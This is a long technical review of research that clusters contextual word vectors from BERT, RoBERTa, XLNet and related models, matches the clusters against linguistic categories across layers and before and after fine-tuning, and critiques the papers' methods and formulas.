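K-means uses less memory, which for most purposes outweighs these differences, and recent studies have largely moved to it. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, for example, uses it on every layer. Ward clustering still has one clear advantage. It produces a tree of merges that records how small concepts combine into larger ones, which a single run of K-means does not. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators examined 187 pairs of neighboring clusters in the tree and judged that 142 of the pairs would also make sense as a single, broader concept.

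Hawasly and colleagues also tried K-means on phrases, which matter for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. In "The acting is great!", for example, the sentiment depends on the words together. The team fine-tuned BERT to classify sentiment and counted the phrases of two to five words in its clusters. K-means found many more than Ward clustering, including some in clusters that were clearly positive or clearly negative. They rightly present this result as preliminary, since a larger count doesn't show that the phrases in a cluster belong together, and clustering more text would raise the count anyway.

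### Clusters that are not round or equal in size

The usual objection to K-means is that it works best when clusters are round and similar in size. The boundary between two K-means clusters lies halfway between their centroids, however wide each cluster is. Suppose a broad group of vectors with a radius of 10 lies next to a tight group with a radius of 1, and their centers are 12 apart. With centroids at these centers, the boundary falls 6 from each, so K-means assigns vectors on the near edge of the broad group to the tight one. Even after K-means updates the centroids, part of the broad group may stay in the wrong cluster.

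Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024), in *To Word Senses and Beyond*, tested this on English text in which annotators had marked the meaning of each noun. They clustered the BERT-large vectors for 52,997 occurrences of 1,560 nouns and compared the clusters with 3,855 concepts from WordNet. When they clustered all the occurrences at once, K-means had an F1 score of 0.56 and bottom-up clustering had 0.60. Most of the gap came from precision, which was 0.48 for K-means and 0.61 for bottom-up clustering, so K-means more often put unrelated nouns together. They concluded that BERT's vectors don't form the nearly round groups that suit K-means.

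That conclusion is stronger than the results support. When Liétard and colleagues clustered the occurrences of each noun separately, K-means scored 0.71 on the full data and bottom-up clustering scored 0.67. The two methods also chose the number of clusters differently. K-means used a fixed proportion of the number of nouns, while bottom-up clustering used a distance threshold. The most important limitation for choosing between K-means and Ward clustering is that they did not test Ward clustering. Their best bottom-up method used average linkage. Ward clustering minimizes the same total as K-means, so it similarly tends to form compact groups.

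The clearest evidence that K-means can make clusters too similar in size comes from speech. In *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery*, Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2026) cut 4.5 hours of recorded English into words and clustered vectors from a speech model, aiming for one cluster per distinct word. A few words are extremely common and most are rare, but K-means produced clusters of nearly equal size. K-means scored 40 out of 100 on a combined measure of phonetic consistency, compared with 67 for average linkage. Slabbert and colleagues note that Ward clustering, like K-means, favors compact clusters, while average linkage does not.

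K-means did nearly as well as average linkage on one part of that score, the purity of the clusters, with 88 against 91. It did much worse on the other part, keeping all the occurrences of one word together, with 26 against 53, because it split common words across many clusters.

Hawasly and colleagues' results are compatible with the weakness that Slabbert and colleagues found, because alignment and coverage measure purity and do not penalize splitting. If K-means divides the determiners into ten pure clusters, all ten count as aligned and the category counts as covered. The weakness should matter less in studies that keep at most 10 or 20 occurrences of each word, because the cap removes most of the difference in frequency between common and rare words. In uncapped data, the number of clusters for a category may partly reflect how often its words occur, so it is a poor guide to how finely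 the model divides that category.

Dalvi and colleagues had a related problem with Ward clustering when they tried to add new words to their annotated clusters. They first assigned each new vector to the nearest centroid, but this worked badly, which they attributed to the clusters being "non-spherical and irregularly shaped". A logistic regression classifier trained on the annotated clusters did better, with a precision of 75% on clusters held out for testing. The irregular shapes may reflect the model's representation space, but may also come partly from the algorithm. Ward clustering never undoes a merge, so it can leave a vector in one cluster even when another centroid is closer.

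### When a few directions dominate the distance

Both algorithms rely on Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences between two vectors across all their dimensions:

‖x − y‖² = (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_d − y_d)²

The formula weights every dimension equally, but a dimension with larger differences contributes more to the sum. This matters because contextual representations are anisotropic, meaning they spread out much more in some directions than in others. Ethayarajh's finding that they occupy a narrow cone is one sign of this.

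The cone itself does little harm to Ward clustering or K-means because both use Euclidean distance, and a large value that all vectors share cancels out of that distance. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but only because both have a large first number. Subtracting the shared part, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. The Euclidean distance is 2 before and after the subtraction.

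Unequal variation is the more serious problem for clustering. Suppose 767 of BERT's 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 and the remaining one has a standard deviation of 30. On average, that dimension accounts for 900 / (900 + 767), or 54%, of the squared distance between two vectors picked at random. The algorithm would mostly group words by whatever that dimension reflects. If it varied with a word's position in the sentence, for instance, the algorithm might separate words that open a sentence from words that don't, without separating percentages from sums of money. A group like this in real data could be important to the model or could just result from one dimension's large variation, and it's impossible to tell which from the clusters alone.

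Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation gives all dimensions equal influence, but it also magnifies those that contain mostly noise. It doesn't help much if the main variation is along directions that combine many dimensions. Slabbert and colleagues normalized the variance of their speech features and reduced the number of dimensions with PCA. They then subtracted the overall average from each word's vector and scaled the result to a length of 1. The squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the clusters depend on direction and not on length. A few directions can still dominate if most of the variation lies along them.

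Sajjad and colleagues applied squared Euclidean distance to the original vectors. A simple check would be to cluster both the original and the rescaled vectors, since a concept that appears in both sets of clusters is less likely to depend on a few dimensions with large values.

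## Matching clusters to known linguistic categories

Clustering a layer produces up to 1,000 lists of words, and researchers then have to work out what the words in each list have in common. People can do this for a sample, as Dalvi and colleagues' annotators did for 279 clusters from BERT's last layer. Sajjad and colleagues wanted to compare seven 12-layer models, or 84,000 clusters at 1,000 per layer, so they had a program compare every cluster with categories that linguists and psychologists had already defined. This method is fast and repeatable, but it can't identify a cluster whose category nobody has defined.

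### The category schemes

The founding studies took their human-defined categories from nine main schemes. The last column shows how the taggers trained by Sajjad and colleagues scored on human-labelled test data.

| Scheme | Example category | Example words | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter sequences | "ace" | place, surface | Spelling |
| Suffixes | "-er" | bigger, taller | Spelling |
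| Casing | Title case | Paris, Monday | Spelling |
| Parts of speech | Plural noun | boys, rackets | Tagger, 48 tags, 96.7% |
| Semantic tags | Month of the year | April, December | Tagger, 73 tags, 96.2% |
| Phrase chunks | Start of a noun phrase | "the" in "the US" | Tagger, 22 tags, 96.9% |
| CCG supertags | PP/NP | "in" in "in the US" | Tagger, 1,272 tags, 94.9% |
| WordNet | Verbs of thinking | think, know | Dictionary lookup |
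| LIWC | Religion | church, pray | Dictionary lookup |

Semantic tags make some distinctions that parts of speech do not. For example, "April" and "Thursday" are both proper nouns, but "April" is tagged as a month and "Thursday" as a day of the week. Chunk tags mark whether a word begins or continues a phrase. The CCG tag PP/NP describes a word that takes a noun phrase on its right and forms a prepositional phrase with it.

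Letter sequences, unlike the other schemes, have no fixed list of categories. For each cluster, Dalvi and colleagues looked for the sequence of two or more letters shared by the most words, and chose the longer one in a tie. Matches are easier to get this way because the category is derived from the cluster itself.

### Labelling the words automatically

A computer can identify a word's suffix or capital letter from the word alone, but it needs the sentence to decide whether "run" is a noun or a verb. Sajjad and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT-style model for each of the four schemes that depend on context, using existing corpora in which people had labelled every word. The training sets had about 37,000 sentences for parts of speech and about 9,000 for chunks. They then used these models to label their news sample. Dalvi and colleagues looked up each word in WordNet and LIWC, so a word gets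 the same labels in every sentence.

The taggers make few mistakes, but a strict threshold magnifies their effect. Suppose a tagger mislabels 3.3% of words at random and a cluster contains 20 words, all of them plural nouns. The tagger has a 14% chance of getting at least two wrong, which would put the cluster below 95%. It has about a 3% chance of getting at least three wrong, which would put the cluster below 90%. Random errors therefore make alignment scores slightly too low. The error rate is probably higher on news from 2018 than on the test data, which came from the same corpora as the training data.

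Systematic tagging errors could instead raise the scores. The part-of-speech tagger is a fine-tuned copy of multilingual BERT, one of the seven models compared, according to *BERT-base-multilingual-cased finetuned for Part-of-Speech tagging*, a model description from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, where most of the team worked. If multilingual BERT tends to confuse certain words, its clusters and the tagger's labels may contain the same confusion, which would then count as agreement. This is unlikely to matter much, because XLM-RoBERTa, which did not supply the tagger, has nearly as many part-of-speech matches, but an independent tagger would still have been a better choice.

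This is much less of a problem for program code, because programming languages have exact grammars. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* takes its syntactic labels from static-analysis tools, which work out a program's structure without running it.

### Alignment and coverage

Hawasly and colleagues give the clearest definitions of the two scores. Write Cₑ for the words in a cluster, Cₕ for the words in a human-defined category, and |C| for the number of words in a set. The share of the cluster that belongs to the category is

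share(Cₑ, Cₕ) = |Cₑ ∩ Cₕ| / |Cₑ|

A cluster aligns if this share is at least the alignment threshold θ for some category. A category counts as covered if the share is at least θ for some cluster. The two scores are then

alignment = aligned clusters / all clusters

coverage = covered categories / all categories

If 19 of the 20 words in a cluster are plural nouns, the share is 19/20 = 0.95, so the cluster aligns with the category of plural nouns at both θ = 0.90 and θ = 0.95. With 18 plural nouns, the share is 0.90 and the cluster aligns only at θ = 0.90. A single tagging error can therefore prevent a match. At θ = 0.95, a cluster with fewer than 20 words aligns only if every word belongs to the category, while at θ = 0.90 this applies only to clusters with fewer than 10.

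Coverage is needed because many clusters can align with the same category. If 200 of 600 clusters contained plural nouns and the rest matched nothing, alignment would be 33%, but coverage of the 48 parts of speech would be 2%. The two scores can also rank models differently. After fine-tuning on parts of speech, BERT had more aligned clusters than RoBERTa (68.3% compared with 56.8%) but slightly lower coverage. Hawasly and colleagues suggest that BERT stores the same information more redundantly, so a high alignment score doesn't necessarily mean that a model distinguishes more categories.

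The number of tags in a scheme also limits its coverage. Each occurrence of a word has only one CCG tag, so a cluster can reach 95% for only one tag. Six hundred clusters can therefore cover at most 600 of the 1,272 CCG tags, or 47%. Hawasly and colleagues average alignment and coverage into a single score. In BERT's last layer, more clusters aligned with CCG tags than with parts of speech, but the score for CCG tags was lower (0.51 versus 0.72), partly because there were too few clusters to cover all the CCG tags.

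### An error in the 2022 formula

The formula in Sajjad and colleagues' preprint has a different denominator. It divides the number of words that a cluster and a category share by J, which they define as the total number of words in the category. The version they published in July 2022 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, has the same formula and definition.

Read literally, this formula would align almost no clusters with a category. Suppose 3,000 of the 25,000 distinct words in the sample are plural nouns. The cluster with 19 plural nouns would score 19/3,000, or 0.6%. A cluster would need 2,700 different plural nouns to reach 90%, but with 1,000 clusters the average cluster has only about 250 vectors. Only very small categories could align, and the formula would ignore any unrelated words in the cluster. For example, a cluster with all 12 months and 200 unrelated words would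 get a perfect score for months.

The reported results can't have come from this formula, since up to 26% of a model's clusters matched a part of speech. Sajjad and colleagues also describe alignment elsewhere in the paper as a share of the words in the cluster, so the error is almost certainly in the notation rather than the results. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, by largely the same team, redefines J as the size of the first of the two concepts being compared, which gives the right share if the cluster comes first. Hawasly and colleagues' version is the better one to use for repeating the work.

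### Results for seven models

Sajjad and colleagues set θ at 90% and averaged the results over each model's layers. They compared BERT with an uncased version, which reads all text in lower case, and a multilingual version. They also included RoBERTa, its multilingual relative XLM-RoBERTa, and two other English models, ALBERT and XLNet. ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer, and XLNet learns to predict words in varying orders. The "any scheme" columns give the percentage of clusters that aligned with at least one category. The paper calls this percentage coverage, but it matches what Hawasly and colleagues call alignment. The coarse columns show results after the team merged detailed tags into broader ones.

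| Model | Any scheme, fine | Any scheme, coarse | Parts of speech, fine | Parts of speech, coarse | Semantic tags, fine | Semantic tags, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6 | 55.3 | 17 | 39 | 10 | 18 |
| BERT-cased | 47.2 | 61.5 | 13 | 42 | 7 | 15 |
| RoBERTa | 50.1 | 62.9 | 18 | 43 | 10 | 20 |
| BERT-uncased | 50.4 | 63.6 | 16 | 43 | 9 | 18 |
| ALBERT | 51.6 | 64.0 | 17 | 42 | 9 | 17 |
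| Multilingual BERT | 66.0 | 77.7 | 26 | 53 | 16 | 26 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 72.4 | 81.0 | 24 | 47 | 11 | 21 |

About half of the clusters in the English models therefore match something on the list. These scores are a poor guide to how capable a model is. XLNet has the lowest score in the table but does better than BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests.

WordNet categories matched 11% to 21% of clusters, depending on the model, and LIWC categories matched 5% to 16%. The two grammatical schemes did worse, matching at most 14% of clusters with CCG tags and 7% with chunk tags. Sajjad and colleagues conclude that the models don't organize syntax in the way these schemes do. The low scores don't mean the models lack the information, since the team's own chunk tagger, which started from a BERT-style model, reached 96.9%. A chunk tag depends on where a word falls in its phrase.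 "Police" begins a noun phrase in "police said" but continues one in "the police", so a cluster that groups occurrences of "police" will mix the two tags.

A match also doesn't establish why the model grouped the words. Between 7% and 11% of clusters matched title case or upper case, but more than 98% of these clusters consisted of named entities, which English capitalizes anyway. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) describes a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few active features from a large learned set. Some features seemed to respond to a part of speech but actually responded to the first token of a sentence. When the researchers put a word with a different part of speech at the start of each sentence, these activations moved to the new word. The study also checks its groups of features on held-out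 text with human labels, which would be a useful check for clusters too.

### Fine tags and coarse tags

The standard part-of-speech tags divide verbs into six forms, including the past tense, the past participle and the form ending in "-ing". A cluster containing "thought", "thinks" and "thinking" matches none of these forms, although every word in it is a verb. Sajjad and colleagues therefore merged the verb tags into one category and did the same for nouns, adjectives and several other groups. In BERT-cased, the share of clusters that matched a part of speech rose from 13% to 42%, and it at least doubled in almost every other model. The share that matched semantic tags, which they merged in the same way, rose less.

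Merging the tags raised BERT-cased's overall score by only 14 points, half the increase in its part-of-speech score. At least half of the clusters that gained a part-of-speech match must therefore have already matched another scheme, so merging only gave them a second description.

Sajjad and colleagues take the increase as a sign that models often learn the coarse division and don't strictly follow the fine one. That is plausible for verbs, where a cluster may group several forms by meaning. However, a broader category is always easier for a cluster to match, so some increase would occur whatever the model had learned.

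### Why BERT also scores 30%

In the first BERT study, Dalvi and colleagues reported that 30% of clusters in layer 12 (297 of 1,000) matched a part of speech. Sajjad and colleagues reported 13% for the same model, but they averaged over layers, including lower ones where part-of-speech clusters are rarer.

The choice of text probably also matters. In Sajjad and colleagues' study, even the best layer of BERT-uncased reached only about 21%. Dalvi and colleagues used rarer words, which include many names, and a cluster of surnames easily matches the proper noun category. Consistent with this, 23% of their layer 12 clusters matched a casing category. Their part-of-speech figure rose to 50% when they used nine coarse tags.

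*On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* reports a third figure for the same model, 17.6%, using sentences from film reviews, 600 clusters per layer and a 95% threshold. These percentages are therefore comparable only between models tested in the same way.

### Whether harder training teaches more linguistics

The two multilingual models have the highest overall scores in the table by a wide margin. BERT-uncased also matches slightly more parts of speech and semantic tags than BERT-cased. Sajjad and colleagues speculate that learning many languages, or learning without capital letters, is a harder training task and so may force a model to learn more about language.

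The results from Sajjad and colleagues suggest that much of the multilingual advantage comes from how the models split words into tokens. A multilingual model's vocabulary has to cover many languages, so the model splits English words into more pieces. Multilingual BERT produced 13% more tokens than BERT-cased from the same text. The shared pieces create clusters based on spelling. Suffixes matched 1% of clusters in BERT-cased and 25% in XLM-RoBERTa, and letter sequences matched up to 48%. Sajjad and colleagues attribute these matches to word splitting.

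If the 48% figure is for XLM-RoBERTa, as the suffix results suggest, then at most 24% of its clusters matched a category without also matching a letter sequence. Many letter sequences, such as "ace", have no linguistic meaning, so a high overall score that depends on them is weak evidence that a model has learned more about grammar or meaning.

The multilingual models also matched more parts of speech, which is better evidence for Sajjad and colleagues' idea, though word splitting could contribute here too. If a model splits "quickly" and "slowly" so that both contain the piece "ly", the shared piece brings the words into one cluster, which will count as a match for adverbs. The researchers could have checked this by counting how many part-of-speech clusters also matched a suffix.

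The film-review results are a useful second test. They give the percentage of clusters that aligned in each model before any fine-tuning:

| Model | Parts of speech | Semantic tags | Chunks | CCG tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-cased | 17.6 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 20.6 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 20.6 | 22.6 | 22.1 | 17.9 |
| ALBERT | 20.4 | 27.3 | 32.6 | 25.6 |

XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT only on parts of speech. ALBERT, trained only on English, did best on the other three schemes and almost tied for first on parts of speech. If training on many languages generally taught a model more linguistics, XLM-RoBERTa should have done better. The models also differ in their training data, vocabulary and design, so neither comparison isolates the difficulty of training. Sajjad and colleagues acknowledge that isolating it would take more controlled experiments, and the idea has little support so far.

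### How many clusters would align by chance

A common category can fill a cluster without the model having grouped anything. The risk depends on how common the category is and how many distinct words the cluster contains. If an algorithm picked 20 words at random, the chance that at least 18 belonged to a given category would be

- less than one in ten million if the category made up 30% of the sample,
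- about 0.4% if it made up 60%,
- about 21% if it made up 80%.

Chance is unlikely to explain a match between a large, varied cluster and an ordinary category. Chance matches are more likely with small clusters and coarse tags. If nouns of all kinds made up 60% of a sample, about 8% of random five-word clusters would consist entirely of nouns. Chance matches on letter sequences are especially likely in tiny clusters, because unrelated words often share a pair of letters, as "garden" and "market" share "ar".

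A baseline for chance matches has to treat each distinct word as a unit, because occurrences of the same word tend to cluster together and usually have the same tag. A cluster with ten occurrences of "table" and ten of "river" has 20 matching labels but only two independent observations. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which gave each distinct word a random tag, are a suitable starting point. Researchers could keep the clusters fixed, shuffle the tags among the distinct words, and count how many clusters still align. Dalvi, Sajjad, Hawasly and their colleagues report no such baseline, so the exact share of their matches due to chance is unknown.

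Grindrod and Grindrod used a chance baseline to test clusters of RoBERTa's static vectors against psychological ratings of words rather than grammatical tags. They compared each of their 200 clusters with 100,000 random sets of tokens of similar size. Seventy-three clusters differed from chance on at least one of six attributes, such as how pleasant a word is or the age at which people learn it. Six clusters passed the test for taboo words, but the researchers discounted two of them because each contained only one token with a taboo rating. A simple percentage could have counted both as perfect matches.

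*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) shows that random shuffling can be too easy a test of whether vectors form real groups. By some measures, K-means clusters of a model's vectors are hundreds of times better separated than shuffled groups. The researchers repeated the comparison on random points with the same overall spread as the real vectors but no linguistic content. The random points came within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of the real result, because K-means finds compact groups in almost any data. The random-point test is deliberately strict, since the categories help produce the spread that the random points copy.

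The same study compared trained models with untrained ones and found about ten times as much category structure after training, which is good evidence that models learn much of this structure from text. An untrained model would also be a useful baseline for alignment, since it splits words into the same pieces as the trained model. Counting the clusters that appear in both would show how many matches come from spelling and repeated words alone.

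## Comparing layers, before and after fine-tuning

Researchers cluster each layer separately, so they can count a category's matches in each layer and see where the category is most common. To do this properly, Dalvi and colleagues would have needed people to label clusters from every layer of BERT. That was too expensive, so they used matches with human-defined categories instead.

### What dominates at each depth

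The table gives the pattern in BERT-cased. The last column shows how many of the 1,000 clusters in layer 12 matched each type of category.

| Category | Where matches are most common | Matches in layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter sequences | Embedding layer | 20 |
| Suffixes | Lower-middle layers | 5 |
| WordNet | Embedding and lower layers | 39 |
| LIWC | Embedding and lower layers | 15 |
| Casing | Upper layers | 229 |
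| Parts of speech | Middle and upper layers | 297 |
| Semantic tags | Middle and upper layers | 96 |
| CCG tags | Middle and upper layers | 87 |
| Phrase chunks | Middle and upper layers | 63 |
| First word of a sentence | Last layers only | 35 |

Letter-sequence clusters become steadily rarer after the embedding layer. Suffix clusters persist through more layers, which Dalvi and colleagues attribute to the grammatical role of suffixes. For example, "-ful" turns a noun into an adjective, while a sequence such as "ome" has no meaning of its own. The WordNet and LIWC clusters in the lower layers group words with similar meanings, such as words for family relations or directions in space. These clusters become rarer after the middle layers.

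Sajjad and colleagues found much the same order in most of their seven models. Parts of speech, semantic tags and the two syntactic schemes were generally most common around layers 8 to 10, and the syntactic matches declined towards the end. Casing rises as parts of speech do because nearly all casing clusters consist of names. No type of category consistently dominated the last layers across the models.

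Dalvi and colleagues were surprised that first-word clusters become prominent only near the top of the network, because BERT's embedding layer already encodes position. Every first word receives the same position vector there, but the differences between the words themselves evidently outweigh it. The clusters may partly reflect capitalization, since annotators also labelled many of those they examined as title case.

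### Models that depart from the pattern

ALBERT's curves are much flatter than those of the other models, and its last layers still contain clusters of every type. Sajjad and colleagues attribute this to its shared weights, which limit how much each layer can specialize.

The number of XLNet clusters that match parts of speech or chunks drops sharply in the last layers, while BERT retains many such clusters. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that a model's last layers adapt to its training objective, so the clusters there reflect concepts specific to that task. XLNet's objective is to predict words in varying orders. The difference in objectives can't be the whole explanation, because multilingual BERT shows a similar drop even though it learns by filling in hidden words, as BERT does.

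In RoBERTa and XLNet, suffix clusters decline from the start rather than peaking in the lower-middle layers as they do in BERT. First-word clusters increase through most layers in both models and level off or decline only in the last few, so their late appearance is partly specific to BERT.

### How much of the pattern is built in

Sajjad and colleagues explain the general trend this way. The lower layers group words by spelling and basic meaning, and the spelling groups are a by-product of splitting words into pieces. Each further layer mixes in more of the surrounding text, so the groups come to reflect each word's role in its sentence.

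The first part of this explanation is well supported. The two multilingual models, which split English words into more pieces, have extra spelling clusters, especially in the lower layers.

The claim about meaning is weaker, because WordNet and LIWC labels ignore context. In the embedding layer, all occurrences of a word have nearly the same vector, so they usually end up in the same cluster. Suppose such a cluster contains 20 words that occur ten times each, and all the occurrences are nouns except that five of the words are verbs half the time. Then 25 of the 200 occurrences are verbs, and only 87.5% are nouns, which is below the 90% threshold for a noun cluster. Mixed uses like these can't prevent a WordNet match, so labels that ignore context have an advantage in the embedding layer. Sajjad and colleagues themselves attribute the downward trend to the fact that both schemes ignore context.

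The fit with dictionary categories weakens in BERT's upper layers, but this does not show that BERT groups words by meaning at the bottom and by grammar at the top. Semantic tags, such as "person" or "month of the year", also describe meaning, but taggers assign them in context, and they become more common in the upper layers. To measure how much of the part-of-speech trend comes from the labels themselves, one could give every word its most frequent part of speech in all contexts and redraw the curve. If the rise towards layers 8 to 10 disappeared, it would be due mainly to the labels. Neither paper reports such a test.

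*From Tokens to Thoughts* offers indirect evidence by comparing K-means clusters with 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, such as furniture and birds, which also don't depend on context. The score was adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Across more than 40 models, static vectors scored about 0.45 on average, and each model's best contextual layer scored about 0.55. BERT-large reached 0.60. Context-free categories can therefore fit a contextual layer better than the static vectors, which goes against a simple account in which context-free meaning fades across the layers. However, choosing the best of dozens of layers favors the contextual vectors, and the study placed the words in controlled prompts instead of news text.

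Another problem is how the founding studies drew their curves. They divided the number of matches in each layer by the category's highest number in any layer:

height at layer l = matches at layer l / most matches in any layer

Every curve therefore reaches 1 somewhere, whether the category peaks at hundreds of clusters or a few dozen. BERT's layer 12 had only 35 first-word clusters, about an eighth as many as part-of-speech clusters. First-word matches were under 1% in Sajjad and colleagues' sample, so the team left them out of the results. Suffix clusters averaged about 1% in BERT-cased, or ten per layer. With numbers this small, a few extra clusters could make a noticeable peak.

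The scaling also makes comparisons between models misleading. BERT-uncased has 186 LIWC clusters in its best layer and multilingual BERT has 65, but both curves reach the same height. For parts of speech, though, multilingual BERT's best layer matches 38.9%, about 18 points more than BERT-uncased's.

The number of distinct words in a cluster may also change with depth. Sajjad and colleagues grouped about ten occurrences of each of 25,000 words into 1,000 clusters, so the average cluster would have 25 distinct words if all the occurrences of each word stayed together. In the upper layers, occurrences of the same word have less similar representations and can end up in several clusters, so the average must be higher. Clusters with fewer distinct words match a category by chance more often, which would inflate the scores of the lower layers. This bias could explain some of the decline in WordNet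 matches. It also makes the rise in grammatical matches more convincing, since they increase despite it.

The main trends held in both of Sajjad and colleagues' robustness checks, one with 600 clusters and one with a sample of rarer words. The order of the layers therefore doesn't depend on one choice of K or one vocabulary. Both checks used the same labels, scaling and clustering algorithm, so they can't detect a bias that comes from any of these.

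### What probes find at the same depths

Probing and clustering give broadly the same order in which linguistic information appears across the layers. Sajjad and colleagues cite earlier probes for chunks and CCG tags that did best on layers 7 and 8 of BERT, close to where their own syntactic clusters peak. *MoLEx* (2025), a study of fine-tuning, probed RoBERTa and found mostly surface information in the early layers, syntax in the middle and semantics later. RoBERTa's last layer did well on almost every probe, unlike BERT's in earlier work. Clustering separates syntax from semantics less clearly, because in BERT the clusters' match with semantic tags rises together with their match with grammatical schemes.

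Probing and clustering differ more on which layers first encode grammar. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, in 25 models, including BERT and its relative DeBERTa. For English, linear probes identified the inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 in every layer. Clustering, by contrast, finds few part-of-speech clusters in BERT's lower layers, even though many parts of speech, such as plural noun and past-tense verb, are defined by inflection.

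Li and Subramani's other result suggests why. Their probes' accuracy at predicting base forms started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth, most of all in BERT-style models. When they gave each word form a random label as a control, probes learned the random labels about as well as the base forms. The base-form probes were therefore probably relying on the word's identity, which becomes harder to read from the vectors in deeper layers. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) cites a similar explanation from earlier work, in which tokens became harder to identify because each attention layer mixed them further.

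In the lower layers, the identity and spelling of words probably account for most of the differences between vectors, so tokens cluster by word and spelling. Information about inflection is already present but affects distances too little to form many clusters. As the influence of word identity weakens in higher layers, grammar has more effect on which vectors are close together. If so, the growing number of grammatical clusters shows where part of speech starts to dominate the distances between vectors, but is poor evidence that BERT works out a word's part of speech in layer 8. Some of the difference between Li and Subramani's two probes may reflect the difficulty of the task, since, as they acknowledge, the probe for base forms must choose among far more possible answers than the probe for inflections.

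In *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025) grouped tokens by the mistakes a model makes, without using probes or clustering vectors. They trained a six-layer BERT to fill in hidden words and linked two tokens if the model often confused each with the other. These links produced groups such as the months, ordinal numbers and a set of mostly Russian names. To compare layers, they froze the lower layers and trained only a new output layer attached to them. In a version trained on 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, average accuracy per token rose from 3.7% with the embedding layer alone to 17% after two layers and 31% after all six. The groups also became sharper towards the output.

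These groups describe which words can replace each other, which differs from how close their vectors are. But groups such as the months are based on meaning and are clearest near the top of the model, which is another reason to doubt that semantic grouping fades with depth.

*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes that studies of layers use very different units, including probe targets, blocks of layers, and geometric measures such as curvature. Agreement between these studies is therefore some evidence about the order of the layers, but can't show the exact layer at which a concept appears.

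### Matching clusters between two versions of a model

Fine-tuning lets researchers change a model deliberately and see which clusters remain. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* examined BERT-cased, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT on three tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another (MNLI), and detecting hate speech.

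The team ran a task's training sentences through the pre-trained model and its fine-tuned version, then made 600 Ward clusters from each layer of both. They matched clusters between the two versions by the same rule they had used to match clusters to human-defined categories. A cluster matched if it had more than five distinct words and at least 95% of its words also belonged to a single cluster from the other version.

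This rule gives different results depending on which version comes first. Suppose fine-tuning splits a cluster of 20 words into two clusters of ten. Each new cluster lies entirely within the old one, so both match it. In the other direction, each new cluster contains only 50% of the old one, so the old cluster matches neither. In *TopoAlign*, Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) offer a method better suited to such cases. It links clusters from two versions whenever they share data points, so a researcher can see groups split and merge. They used it, for example, to compare BERT's final layer at two stages of fine-tuning.

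For the film-review task, the overlap between the pre-trained and fine-tuned models' clusters declined with depth and practically disappeared in the top layers. Even in the embedding layer, only 52% of clusters matched for BERT, 46% for XLM-RoBERTa and 38% for ALBERT. In XLM-RoBERTa, some clusters from the upper layers of the pre-trained model appeared in lower layers after fine-tuning. ALBERT overlapped with its pre-trained version only in the first two or three layers. Since its layers share one set of weights, fine-tuning can't change the upper layers without changing the lower ones.

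The team concluded that fine-tuning changes every layer substantially, which is probably an overstatement for the lower layers. Ward clustering never undoes a merge, so a slight shift in the vectors can change an early merge and every merge that depends on it. The 95% rule then rejects matches between clusters that are mostly the same. The rule is strict even within a single pre-trained model, where different layers shared up to 40% of their clusters through layer 5 and less than 10% in higher layers. Clustering slightly altered vectors from the same layer would have shown how much overlap is lost without any fine-tuning.

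*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (Nadipalli, 2025) found much less change in the early layers. Nadipalli fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, app reviews and news headlines, and compared the average vectors before and after. Their cosine similarity was close to 1.0 in the early layers and dropped noticeably after layer 10, most steeply for the headlines. But averaging can hide changes. If fine-tuning moves positive reviews one way and negative reviews the other, the two shifts may cancel out. Vectors that lie in a narrow cone also have high cosine similarity to begin with.

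Nadipalli's other experiment also seems at odds with the idea that lower layers stay stable. He trained sparse autoencoders on layers 3, 6 and 12 and examined the three features that varied most. Those in layer 3 responded mainly to words such as prepositions and articles before fine-tuning, and to "cast", "plot" and "director" after fine-tuning on film reviews. Because he examined so few features and trained separate autoencoders for each version of the model, this difference may partly reflect which features he happened to compare. Both studies found the largest changes in the top layers.

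### How the upper layers reorganize around the task

In pre-trained BERT, clusters that match parts of speech occur throughout the model and make up at most 23% of the clusters in any layer. After fine-tuning on film reviews, they remain in the lower and middle layers but fall below 5% in the final ones. In a copy fine-tuned to label parts of speech, their share in the final layers instead rises to about 84%. This contrast is the study's best evidence that the upper layers reorganize around the task, because if fine-tuning only disrupted existing clusters, both copies would have lost their part-of-speech clusters.

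Other categories declined as well. The table gives the percentage of all clusters that matched before and after fine-tuning on film reviews.

| Model | Semantic tags | Chunks | CCG tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-cased | 23.5 → 17.0 | 27.3 → 21.4 | 20.6 → 15.1 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 22.6 → 18.0 | 22.1 → 19.9 | 17.9 → 15.2 |
| ALBERT | 27.3 → 5.3 | 32.6 → 8.2 | 25.6 → 4.1 |

BERT lost between a fifth and just over a quarter of its matches in these schemes, while ALBERT lost between about 75% and 84%. The pattern was similar for the other two tasks. Results for BERT were consistent between 600 and 1,000 clusters, so they don't depend on one value of K. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* has since compared clusters before and after fine-tuning in models of program code.

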